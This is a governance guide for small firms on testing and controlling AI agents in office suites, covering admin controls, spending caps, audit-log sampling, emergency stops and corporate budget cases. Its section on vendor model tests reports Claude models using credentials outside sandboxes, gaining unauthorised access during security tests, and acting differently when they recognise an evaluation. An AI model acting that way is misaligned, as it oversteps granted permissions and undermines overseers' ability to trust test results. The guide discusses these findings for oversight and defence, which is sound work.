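An administrator's account is a poor choice for the first test because it often has extra permissions. Some faults have shown up in ordinary accounts but not on the settings page. Microsoft's *Classic Outlook Copilot Chat appears available for GCC-M users* (2025) confirmed that Copilot Chat still appeared in one version of Outlook after administrators had removed people's licences or blocked the app. The fault affected customers on a US government version of Microsoft 365, and Microsoft scheduled a fix for July 2025. Digital Watch's *Copilot policy flaw allows unauthorized access to AI agents* reports that employees could still install some agents under a policy meant to block all users, so administrators had to disable those agents one at a time.

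The tester should try to edit a record through a read-only connector, and then through the browser. They should also try to connect a private mailbox, publish an agent and ask a Slack agent about a file the account can't open. A good way to test confidential email is to do what Office365ITPros did, which was to send a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and ask Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the contents. A firm should put one such message in every mail folder, since the 2026 fault affected only two folders.

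If the agent declines a forbidden request, the tester still has to find out why. The model may have declined an action that the runtime would have allowed, and it could accept a reworded request the next day. A blocked call in the record, or a tool missing from the agent's list, is much better evidence that the control works. The tester also has to check that a permitted action succeeds, because otherwise an agent with a broken connector would pass every test.

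The cap test can easily go wrong with Microsoft's spending policies, because a small test cap has no effect if a more generous policy for all users also covers the account. In the starting configuration for the 100-person firm, the main policy covers only 15 people, so the test accounts can have their own policy. If the settings page requires at least 2,000 credits per user, as one administrator found, each test account will cost about $20.

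The testers should start several tasks just before usage reaches the cap, then compare the credits used with the cap. The difference is the actual overshoot, which can replace the firm's estimate. They should also leave a harmless scheduled task in place and check whether it starts again on the first of the next month.

The stop test gives the agent slow, harmless work, such as adding a numbered line to a test spreadsheet about once a minute for an hour. The tester schedules a second run for 20 minutes later and closes the laptop. An administrator then tries to stop both the current run and the scheduled one. The spreadsheet's version history shows when the last line was added, which is better evidence than a status page that displays "stopped".

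Some vendors make the settings comparison easy to automate. Anthropic lets Enterprise customers read each organisation's current settings through the Compliance API, so a program can save a copy every night and list the differences. OpenAI records every change to every workspace agent (April 2026). A small firm without these tools can compare screenshots of each settings page, though this is tedious.

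The comparison can't detect a change in what a setting does. Microsoft's *Decoupling admin controls for agents on/off from Researcher and Analyst* (2025) announced that, from 15 December 2025, two of Copilot's agents would stay available to licensed users even where an administrator had set agent access to "No users". The saved copy and the live setting would both still read "No users". To remove the two agents, an administrator had to block each one in a separate inventory. The first test therefore also needs repeating after an update.

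### How many test actions are enough

The record test relies on a simple calculation. If the system fails to record a share *p* of all actions, the chance that it records all *n* test actions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who finds every action can rule out, with 95% confidence, any miss rate high enough to make that chance less than 5%. The upper bound is therefore

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the firm performs 300 actions and finds all of them, the miss rate is below about 1%, assuming the actions are independent and representative of real work.

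If the firm divides the 300 actions equally among six surfaces and five kinds of action, such as reading a file or sending an email, each of the 30 combinations gets ten. Ten successes for one combination, such as emails sent from a phone, show only that its miss rate is below about 26%.

| Actions performed, all found | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
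| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

To lower the bound to 1% for each combination, the firm would need about 9,000 actions, which is far too many for an administrator with half a day a week. Ten test actions are still useful. If a surface records nothing, the first action will show it. If it records events only half the time, as may have happened in Copilot Studio, one action has a 50% chance of missing the fault, while ten have about a 0.1% chance. If a fault affects only one action in ten, the firm would find all ten test actions recorded, and so miss the fault, about 35% of the time.

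The overall figure of 1% can also mislead. If 60% of the firm's real actions are emails from the desktop app, and the testers sent only ten such emails, the records could be missing more than 15% of real actions and still be consistent with the test results. It is better to test each of the 30 combinations once, then repeat the one or two that matter most until each has been tested a total of 59 times. For most offices, these will include sending email.

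Ten actions in a single session are hardly independent, because one broken connection could keep all of them out of the log. Testers should spread the actions over several days, accounts and computers. Each action needs its own number, and the tester has to check that its log entry exists and that the details are correct. In the 2025 audit fault, the entries did not show which file Copilot had used.

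Datadog waited 24 hours before concluding that an event was missing, a sensible rule for other suites too. The tester should then search both the vendor's own log and the central security log. SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026), a guide from a security training organisation, warns that Copilot's audit events silently disappear from a firm's monitoring if one subscription lapses. It also describes a common feed that carries only about 40% of Microsoft's audit activity by default, and nothing in the data reveals the gap. An event that appears in the vendor's log but not the central one therefore points to a problem with the firm's own set-up.

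An event can also be missing because of billing. Microsoft says Purview records activity in other vendors' AI applications only if the customer has turned on pay-as-you-go billing for it. If one action out of 300 is missing, the upper bound rises only to about 1.6%, but the tester should still find out why, because the same fault may affect every action of that kind.

### Stopping an agent that is doing harm

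Suppose an agent is updating renewal dates in the customer database and writing them to the wrong records. A sales manager notices on Friday afternoon, when the agent has changed 60 records and has 200 left.

The administrator should pause the run before investigating it. The employee who started the task can often do this fastest, if somebody can reach them. An administrator can unpublish or delete a shared ChatGPT agent from the admin console (April 2026). Unpublishing is better because the firm will want to examine the agent's instructions later. OpenAI's overview doesn't state whether either step ends a run already in progress, so the firm should check this in the stop test.

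The administrator then revokes the agent's access to the customer database. It is safest to do this in the database itself, since that works even if the suite's own controls have failed. The agent may keep running and using credits, but it can no longer change records. However, some applications accept a login they have already issued until it expires, perhaps an hour later, so the administrator should watch the database's log until the changes stop. If several agents share one login, revoking it cuts off access for all of them. Giving each agent a separate service account avoids this.

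Disabling the schedule prevents the agent from starting again on Monday morning, but the administrator also has to look for other triggers, such as a Slack message or an incoming email. In Cowork, administrators can't switch off just one employee's scheduled task, so they need the employee's help or may have to turn off Cowork for more people than they would like.

Before anyone deletes the agent or repairs the data, the firm should save the transcript, telemetry, database log and agent settings. Some events arrive late, so the firm should export the logs again the next day. It should also list every place that might hold records before searching any of them.

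Anthropic missed an incident because its first search was incomplete. It searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, and announced three on 30 July 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering files for the safety organisation METR. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An office has far fewer records, but it can just as easily make the same mistake by searching the Cowork sessions and forgetting the chats.

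Undoing the changes comes last because repairs can overwrite evidence. Restoring Thursday night's backup would correct the 60 records but erase everything else staff entered on Friday. It is safer to work through the database's list of the agent's edits, newest first, and restore each old value unless a person has changed that record since. For emails, the firm has to tell the recipients, and the account manager is probably the right person to do it. OpenAI lets builders republish an earlier version of an agent, which may remove a faulty instruction but doesn't repair any records.

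### Why removing a licence or using up a budget may not be enough

An administrator under pressure may revoke the employee's licence because it's a familiar step. This may stop them from starting new work, but agents they built for others can remain. If an agent uses a shared connection, its access doesn't depend on its creator's licence either. Microsoft's *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* (2025) describes separate controls for blocking or deleting agents whose creators have left the company.

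Exhausting a budget is an even less reliable way to stop an agent. The connector's login stays valid, and a faulty scheduled task could resume when Microsoft restores access on the first of the month. An administrator who hasn't heard about the incident may also raise the limit before then because an employee has requested more credits. Another service or vendor with its own budget won't stop at all.

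| Emergency measure | What it may leave in place |
|---|---|
| Removing the employee's licence | Published agents, shared connections and schedules |
| Letting the budget run out | Connector access, the current task and next month's scheduled runs |
| Blocking the agent in one application | The same agent on other surfaces |
| Deleting the chat or agent | Changes already made, with less evidence about them |

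Blocking an agent can do less than an administrator expects. Microsoft's *Manage SharePoint agents in Copilot Control System* (2025) explains that blocking a SharePoint agent through the new controls affected only Copilot Chat. Blocking also doesn't reverse changes or preserve records, so the person on duty needs the whole procedure on one page, with the names of people who can revoke access in each connected application.

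### What vendors' model tests add

Vendors also test how their models behave before releasing them. In some tests, they put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox and give it a routine task. Something outside the sandbox, such as a file or password, would help the model finish.

Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, as Pogorelec (2026) reported for the news site Help Net Security in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. This matters for offices because Mythos 5.2 shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, which Anthropic offers in Cowork.

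The result depends heavily on what counts as a failure. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, found that recent Claude models reached outside their sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, the newest models used what they found without reasonable grounds for thinking they were allowed to in only 0.6% to 1.6% of cases. An office may care about the larger figure too, because an agent that opens the payroll folder has read confidential data even if it never uses it.

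Buyers can use these tests to compare how models behave when given the same opportunity to exceed their limits. The drop from 39% to 3.1% is a good reason to prefer the newer model. In Anthropic's Siren tests, describing the sandbox's limits and telling the model to stop and report when it lacked permission reduced attempts to reach outside it by 68% to 96%. A firm can easily add similar instructions to its agents, but it should still enforce the limits through connector permissions.

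A firm can't multiply 3.1% by its number of tasks to predict incidents, because every test scenario contained a weakness and something worth taking, and most office tasks don't. In the Siren tests, the models also ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, and Anthropic warns against treating the results as real-world rates. On the other hand, no vendor has tested the firm's own combination of shared logins, old folders and approval rules.

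The models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits of its behaviour. In 43% of transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. For Opus 5.5 the share was 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic doesn't report how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because without that information a buyer can't tell whether the test results are too favourable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

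A firm's own tests have the same weakness if they look artificial. This hardly matters for tests of a cap or a log, which should work whether or not the model detects signs of a test. But to test whether an agent would use a password it came across, the firm has to make the request and files look like ordinary work.

### Watching agents during real work

Pre-release tests can't replace monitoring of live work, where the agent has real data and the permissions the firm has actually granted it. Anthropic's view of its models changed after release. Its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low, citing uncertainty after the recent security-test incidents. The company had found such incidents by searching records of its models' actions.

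Reading a few transcripts each week is a weak way to find rare problems. If 15 people each run five tasks a day, they run 375 in a working week. If the agent exceeds its instructions in one task out of a hundred, an administrator who reads 20 randomly chosen transcripts has less than a one in five chance of seeing a case.

Automatic rules can check every recorded action. For example, they can alert the firm when an agent emails an outside address for the first time, changes many more records than usual or keeps trying an action after a refusal. The firm can also plant a decoy login in a shared folder. The login gives access to nothing, and no legitimate task needs it, so any attempt to use it deserves immediate attention. A tester should trigger each alert once a month, because an alert that has not gone off may be broken.

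Alerts based on logs can come too late, so the firm still needs controls that act beforehand. Besides blocks and approvals, Anthropic offers inference hooks, which send each prompt they cover to a company's own security server before the model processes it. The server can reject the prompt, which could stop some bad requests before any work begins, but someone has to write the rules and keep the server running.

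The person who receives an alert should have permission to pause the agent without asking its owner. If they have to wait for a reply on a Friday evening, a harmful task could run all weekend. Pausing a task that turns out to be harmless usually delays it by a few minutes.

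## What organisations have done to keep control

Companies that describe how they control agents mostly write about money. Microsoft has also published its rules for the agents its own employees build.

### Microsoft's rules for its own employees

Employees at Microsoft with little technical background could suddenly build agents, and the IT department worried that these might expose data to the wrong people, according to the company's *Riding the wave of agents washing over Microsoft with good governance*, an undated account from 2025 or earlier. The department also worried that several teams might each build an agent to answer questions about personnel policy, and colleagues wouldn't know which one to believe.

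The department governs agents mainly through containers, such as SharePoint sites, where agents and their data are kept. A site's rules apply to every agent built on it, so nobody has to review each one. Employees don't need a review to make an agent that only answers questions from SharePoint documents, although IT will take it down on request.

Microsoft added controls for more capable agents that become stricter as an agent reaches more people. In Copilot Studio, an employee can share an agent from a personal development environment with up to ten people. An agent for the company-wide catalogue must pass reviews for security, privacy, accessibility and responsible AI, much like an app from professional developers.

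Microsoft deletes an employee's personal agents when that person leaves. For a team's agent, someone must periodically confirm that the team still needs it and that it follows the rules. This check covers agents that deletion would miss because their builder has only moved to another department, such as one that writes a Friday status report. Personal agents can be shared with at most ten people, which makes deletion easier to accept because few people lose an agent they rely on.

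Exempting agents that only read is the weakest part of the scheme, because it relies on every site having the right permissions, and an agent makes a carelessly shared payroll file much easier to find. Microsoft gives no figures for how many agents it has deleted or how many incidents the rules prevented, and it sells the tools it describes. Its account shows that a very large company can run such rules, but not how well they work. A small firm could copy the sharing limit and the deletion rule at almost no cost.

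### Uber's budget overrun

Uber encouraged its roughly 5,000 engineers to use Claude Code and had spent its whole AI budget for 2026 by April, according to the IET, a British engineering institution. On 2 June, Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported that Uber had limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each agentic coding tool. An engineer who used three tools could therefore spend $4,500 a month.

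*Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026) describes a different system that Uber had in place by late August, with a single spending tier covering all the tools an engineer works with directly. Uber sends alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of expected spending, and a manager can approve a move to a higher tier. Medisetty, an Uber engineer, writes that the company wanted to avoid strict caps. Uber seems to have loosened its rules after a few months' experience, but Medisetty doesn't give the amounts, so the shared tier could allow less spending than the separate caps did together.

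Between February and August, the number of people using agents each week grew sevenfold, and their weekly requests grew 9.4-fold. Total spending has been roughly stable since April. On a single model, the cost per 1,000 requests fell almost 34% from its peak.

Uber's efficiency improved by much less than the 9.4-fold rise in requests suggests. If spending had been flat since February, that rise would mean the average request had become 89% cheaper, but spending was still rising until April, and Uber also moved work to cheaper models.

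Uber's engineers looked for savings by splitting the bill into six parts:

spending = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

Uber wanted the number of users and sessions to grow, so it tried to reduce the other four cost factors. Because the factors multiply, cutting each of those four by 20% would make a session 59% cheaper.

Uber made several of its savings by changing defaults. Its tools now shorten a conversation once it reaches 400,000 tokens, use medium reasoning effort and give subagents a cheaper model. Uber also had the model provider store conversations for reuse for an hour instead of five minutes, except for subagents, which finish quickly. Storing text costs 1.25 times the normal price for five minutes or twice the normal price for an hour, and rereading stored text costs a tenth of the normal price. If an engineer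 returns after 20 minutes, Uber would have to pay for five-minute storage a second time, for a total of 2.5 times the normal price. With hour-long storage, it pays only for the reread, for a total of 2.1 times the normal price.

Connectors cost money even when nobody uses them. The descriptions of one office suite's 49 tools took up about 22,000 tokens, and the runtime resent them at every step. That adds up to 660,000 tokens over 30 steps, though most of them cost less because they are reused. Uber's agents now look up a tool only when they need it. Customers of a packaged suite usually can't make this change themselves, but they can turn off connectors that nobody uses.

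Uber's finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, credited better defaults, cheaper models and letting employees see what they spend, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Uber controls token spend, outlines AI use cases*. Uber changed all of these within a few months, so it is impossible to tell how much the alerts and tiers contributed. The work was also mostly programming, where companies can measure results more easily than in sales.

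### Limits by role, project and model

Salesforce's limits are closer to what an ordinary office needs. Business of GTM's *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (2026) describes a memo from Miguel Milano, the company's president and chief operating officer, to sales, customer success and services staff. Some of these staff had spent thousands of dollars a month on tokens in the previous quarter. The memo set monthly token budgets of $1,000 for technical sales roles, $500 for technical roles in customer success and services, and $100 for non-technical staff.

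A second-line manager can approve spending up to 20% over the limit. Above that, and up to three times the limit, the employee has to justify the expected return. The head of the unit and the finance department have to agree to anything higher. This is sensible for large amounts, but a salesperson with a $100 budget who needs another $25 has to write a justification, which could easily cost the company more than $25 in working time.

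Milano reported in a memo that a pilot team was "operating well under budget by month two with no drop in output". The memo doesn't give the team's size or explain how anyone measured its output. A Salesforce spokesperson said there were no companywide individual budgets and that team leaders decide. In countries with works councils, managers see only pooled spending, which suggests a company can run such budgets without showing managers each person's use.

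From 1 October 2026, Accenture paid centrally for $29 of Claude use per person per month and charged the rest to a project or team, according to *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media. Some employees had been spending $500 to $1,000 a month. Several tried to move to a premium plan, which includes $250 of use a week, so that their projects wouldn't have to pay. One wrote that the company had withdrawn their access altogether.

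Accenture told Forbes that it had not firmly limited access and that the $29 illustrated one part of its funding approach (Waterschoot, 2026, *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*). The correction is fair, since an employee whose project will fund it can spend far more. Accenture has not published how much the change saved.

Citi switched off Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and GPT-5.5 for employees on 24 June, according to 404 Media reporting cited in *Major Companies Throttle Employee AI Access as Costs Exceed Budgets* (Nolan, 2026). Citi's supplier had just moved from flat subscriptions to usage-based billing, and employees shared one pool of credits. An internal email named these models as the main cause of high consumption. Citi chose the models from its own usage data, which is a better basis than a price list, but it is not known whether its bill fell.

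### Surveys of spending and control

In a survey of 107 enterprises by VentureBeat, a technology news publisher, 21% had no way to stop a runaway agent's spending as it happened. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reported on 20 August that these companies relied only on checks after the event, such as reading logs. The respondents included software engineers, product managers and data executives who build AI systems, so the results are weak evidence about firms that only bought an office suite.

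The median enterprise used three orchestration platforms, which are products for building and coordinating agents. A cap set in one would not stop an agent running on another. More than two-thirds of respondents planned to change platforms within a year, and they would then have to set up and test their controls again.

Even if the 107 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on the 21% would be about eight percentage points. The difference between enterprises with at least 10,000 employees (18%) and smaller ones (23%) is therefore too small to mean much. The true share with nothing to stop an agent's spending may also be higher than 21%, because another quarter of respondents named routing work to cheaper models as their control, which slows spending without stopping it. But respondents seem to have picked one answer each, so some of that quarter may also have a spending cap.

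Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) report in *TokenBudgeting*, published on 30 June, that most of the companies their firm, SemiAnalysis, talked with had a hard cap on employees' AI use. The firm talked with more than 50 companies, partly at an AI conference. The comparison with VentureBeat's finding is rough, but the two are compatible because a monthly cap on people may not cover an agent that runs under its own account. SemiAnalysis doesn't depend on selling budget controls, but it sells forecasts of AI companies' revenue, and it didn't choose the companies at random.

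| Organisation | Limit per employee | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, non-technical sales staff | $100 a month | Business of GTM, Nov 2026 |
| A US aerospace and defence manufacturer | $250 a month | Huang and colleagues, June 2026 |
| A large pharmaceutical company | $500 a month | Huang and colleagues, June 2026 |
| Uber | $1,500 a month for each coding tool | Bloomberg, June 2026 |
| Workday and Stripe | About $2,000 a month | Huang and colleagues, June 2026 |
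| JPMorgan, some Claude Code users | $2,000 a month | Business of GTM, Nov 2026 |
| Coinbase, some staff | $500 to $5,000 a week | Business of GTM, Nov 2026 |

The higher limits are mostly for programmers and data scientists, so they are a poor guide for a firm buying an office suite. Salesforce's $100 limit is the most relevant, at two and a half times Microsoft's default for Copilot.

Few employees reach such limits at most of the companies SemiAnalysis talked to. The firm also cites data from Ramp, which sells software for managing company spending, showing that Ramp's customers at the 99th percentile spend almost $90,000 a year per employee on AI, those at the 90th about $7,300, and the median customer $136. Huang and colleagues conclude that press reports of runaway bills at Uber and Meta are overstated. They are probably right about the typical company, though a firm with one badly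 scheduled agent can still get a large bill.

Vendors' customer stories contain almost no information about how organisations control agents. Anthropic reports that Zapier used Cowork to find engineering bottlenecks, that Jamf used it to turn a performance review into a 45-minute guided self-evaluation, and that the investment firm Airtree used it to prepare for board meetings. The only source for these cases is Anthropic's announcement of its own product. They suggest uses for an agent but do not cover what the work cost, who approved it or what went wrong.

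### From leaderboards to limits

Early in 2026, some technology companies encouraged employees to use as much AI as possible, which became known as tokenmaxxing. According to Huang and colleagues, a Meta employee built a dashboard ranking the company's 250 heaviest AI users, and people had agents do research for hours just to climb the ranking. Landymore (2026) reported in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* that Meta also counted AI use in performance reviews.

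Amazon had a similar ranking, KiroRank, based on how much employees used its AI development platform. *微软叫停Tokenmaxxing！预算卡死，超限自负* (听雨, 2026) reports that some employees ran needless agent tasks to improve their position, and that Amazon closed the ranking at the end of May. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, asked employees not to use AI just for the sake of it.

Limits soon replaced the rankings. Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T were all capping employees' use by mid-June. From July, Microsoft gave each division a target for its token spending, made a cheaper model the internal default and let employees see their own costs, according to IT之家's *微软为内部“AI热”降温* (2026). In November, Tilo's *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap* (2026) reported that Apple had lowered its existing cap.

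Some Microsoft employees were unhappy, and one asked how ordinary customers could afford these products if the company that hosts them had to worry about its internal bill. About 350 employees had entered their monthly AI spending in a voluntary spreadsheet, and the median was around $300, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use after one worker spent $28,000*. Medians ranged from $134 in the division that works with customers and partners to $975 in the one that builds AI tools. The entries are self-reported and come from a tiny share of the workforce, but they suggest that a single limit will rarely suit a whole company.

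Some people still think heavy use is a good sign. But even if good employees use more AI, using more doesn't make an employee good, and once managers reward token use, they can no longer use it to identify good employees. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that process tokens, said in March that it would be alarming if an engineer paid $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. SemiAnalysis has a better argument, which is that its own best performers use the most tokens, and it has set no limits for that reason.

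Andrew Macdonald, Uber's chief operating officer, argued that a company needs to connect its token spending to useful features and weigh it against the cost of hiring people. Uber now does something similar for its automated agents by tracking the cost of each completed result, such as a code review or an accepted change, along with a sign of quality, such as how often someone has to reverse the change.

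An office could do the same with client reviews. Suppose one account manager spends $60 on 20 reviews and has to redo one, while another spends $30 on five and redoes none. Someone looking only at usage could call the first either wasteful or industrious. The first spends about $3.20 per usable review and the second spends $6. The second may have more difficult clients, so the difference is a reason to ask questions rather than a measure of performance.

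Tight limits can also distort behaviour. When the aerospace manufacturer introduced its $250 limit, some heavy users used it up in four days. At companies with Microsoft 365, employees draft ideas in the free Copilot chat before using metered tokens on another product. This saves money and is often sensible, but it splits the record of one piece of work between two vendors.

Cheaper models alone are unlikely to end the pressure on budgets. Fortune (2026) cites a brief in which the consultancy Bain found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while consumption grew by 450%. Those figures imply that spending rose to 2.75 times its earlier level.

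### Central teams, departments and mixed forms

The cases also differ in who makes the decisions and who pays.

| Form | How it works | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central team | One team sets the rules and manages a shared budget | Citi's credits and models | The team rarely knows what a task is worth |
| Departments | Each unit or project has its own budget | Microsoft's divisions; a large US airline | Units may adopt different rules for the same risk |
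| Mixed | The centre sets the rules and funds basic use, and departments pay for more | Accenture | People argue about which budget should pay |

The airline, which Huang and colleagues don't name, goes furthest in giving budgets to the people who benefit. Its finance team sets aside part of a project's expected revenue for expenses such as travel and contractors, and that money now covers agent use too. A project manager can decide whether an agent is worth more than a contractor. The method works poorly for departments without their own revenue, such as personnel or legal.

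Waterschoot favours paying for a base allowance centrally and charging further use to project codes, which is close to Accenture's design. The allowance has to cover ordinary work, or people will need a code for almost everything. At Microsoft's prices, $29 would pay for about five medium Cowork tasks a month. Accenture's employees responded to its scheme by asking for premium accounts, so that the cost would go back to the central budget.

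Splitting control between departments and a central team makes the most sense if the firm divides it by type of decision. A department's manager can reasonably decide how much agent work to buy, because the department pays for its own overspending. Permissions, records and the emergency stop belong with the central team, because a department that gives an agent too much access can expose the whole firm's data. In a 100-person firm, that team may be the part-time administrator and a deputy.

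### Insiders or ordinary software

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that companies should manage AI models roughly as they manage employees with access to important systems. He points out that engineers can trace a fault in traditional software to particular code, but can't trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights. A model may make mistakes, or an attacker may take control of it. He therefore wants companies to assume that a model is compromised and limit what it can do from the start.

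Nadella's central proposal is to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". The controls on what a model can access and do should sit outside the model. No model should verify its own work or control the evidence needed to judge it. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, and companies should tell those affected when a system fails.

The rival view is that agents are applications and a company should extend its existing rules to them. Microsoft's IT department takes roughly this position. It treats an employee's personal agent like any other app, and advises customers to start with existing application rules and add a few for agents. Mykhailo Sydorchuk, who works on Microsoft 365 there, thinks extending existing controls "shouldn't be too difficult" because most organisations already have them.

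There are good reasons to treat agents as software. Companies already know how to assign an owner to an application, review its access and retire it. Comparing an agent to an employee can also mislead, because an agent has no career to lose and no colleagues who might notice it behaving strangely. A manager who thinks of it as a trusted junior employee may give it more freedom than its record justifies.

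Ordinary software reviews depend on a program continuing to behave as it did in testing. An agent chooses its steps during the task, and a sentence in an incoming email can change them. A review before publication can establish which tools the agent has, but not every way it might combine them. This is the best reason to keep limiting and monitoring an agent after approval, as Nadella proposes.

The two views overlap. Nadella traces the idea of controls that a program can't bypass to computer security in the 1970s, and separate identities, limited privileges and activity logs are standard practice for both software and staff. The views differ most over read-only agents. Microsoft's IT department lets employees publish some of these without review, while someone concerned about insider threats would worry about what the agent could read and with whom it might share that information.

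Nadella also has a commercial interest, since Microsoft sells identity and monitoring products for agents. The company itself fell short of the principle on disclosure in its handling of the 2025 gap in Copilot's audit log. Neither point makes the principles wrong, and customers can use them to question any vendor, including Microsoft.

*Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) suggests adding AI agents to the delegations register, the list organisations keep of who may approve what and up to which amount. A bank doesn't let a brilliant analyst sign for its treasury account, because ability and permission are separate matters. A firm could keep ordinary application rules for agents that draft documents for one person, and add an agent to the register once it can send messages, change shared records or use a shared connection. The entry for a client-review agent might allow it only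 to email existing clients after the account manager approves.
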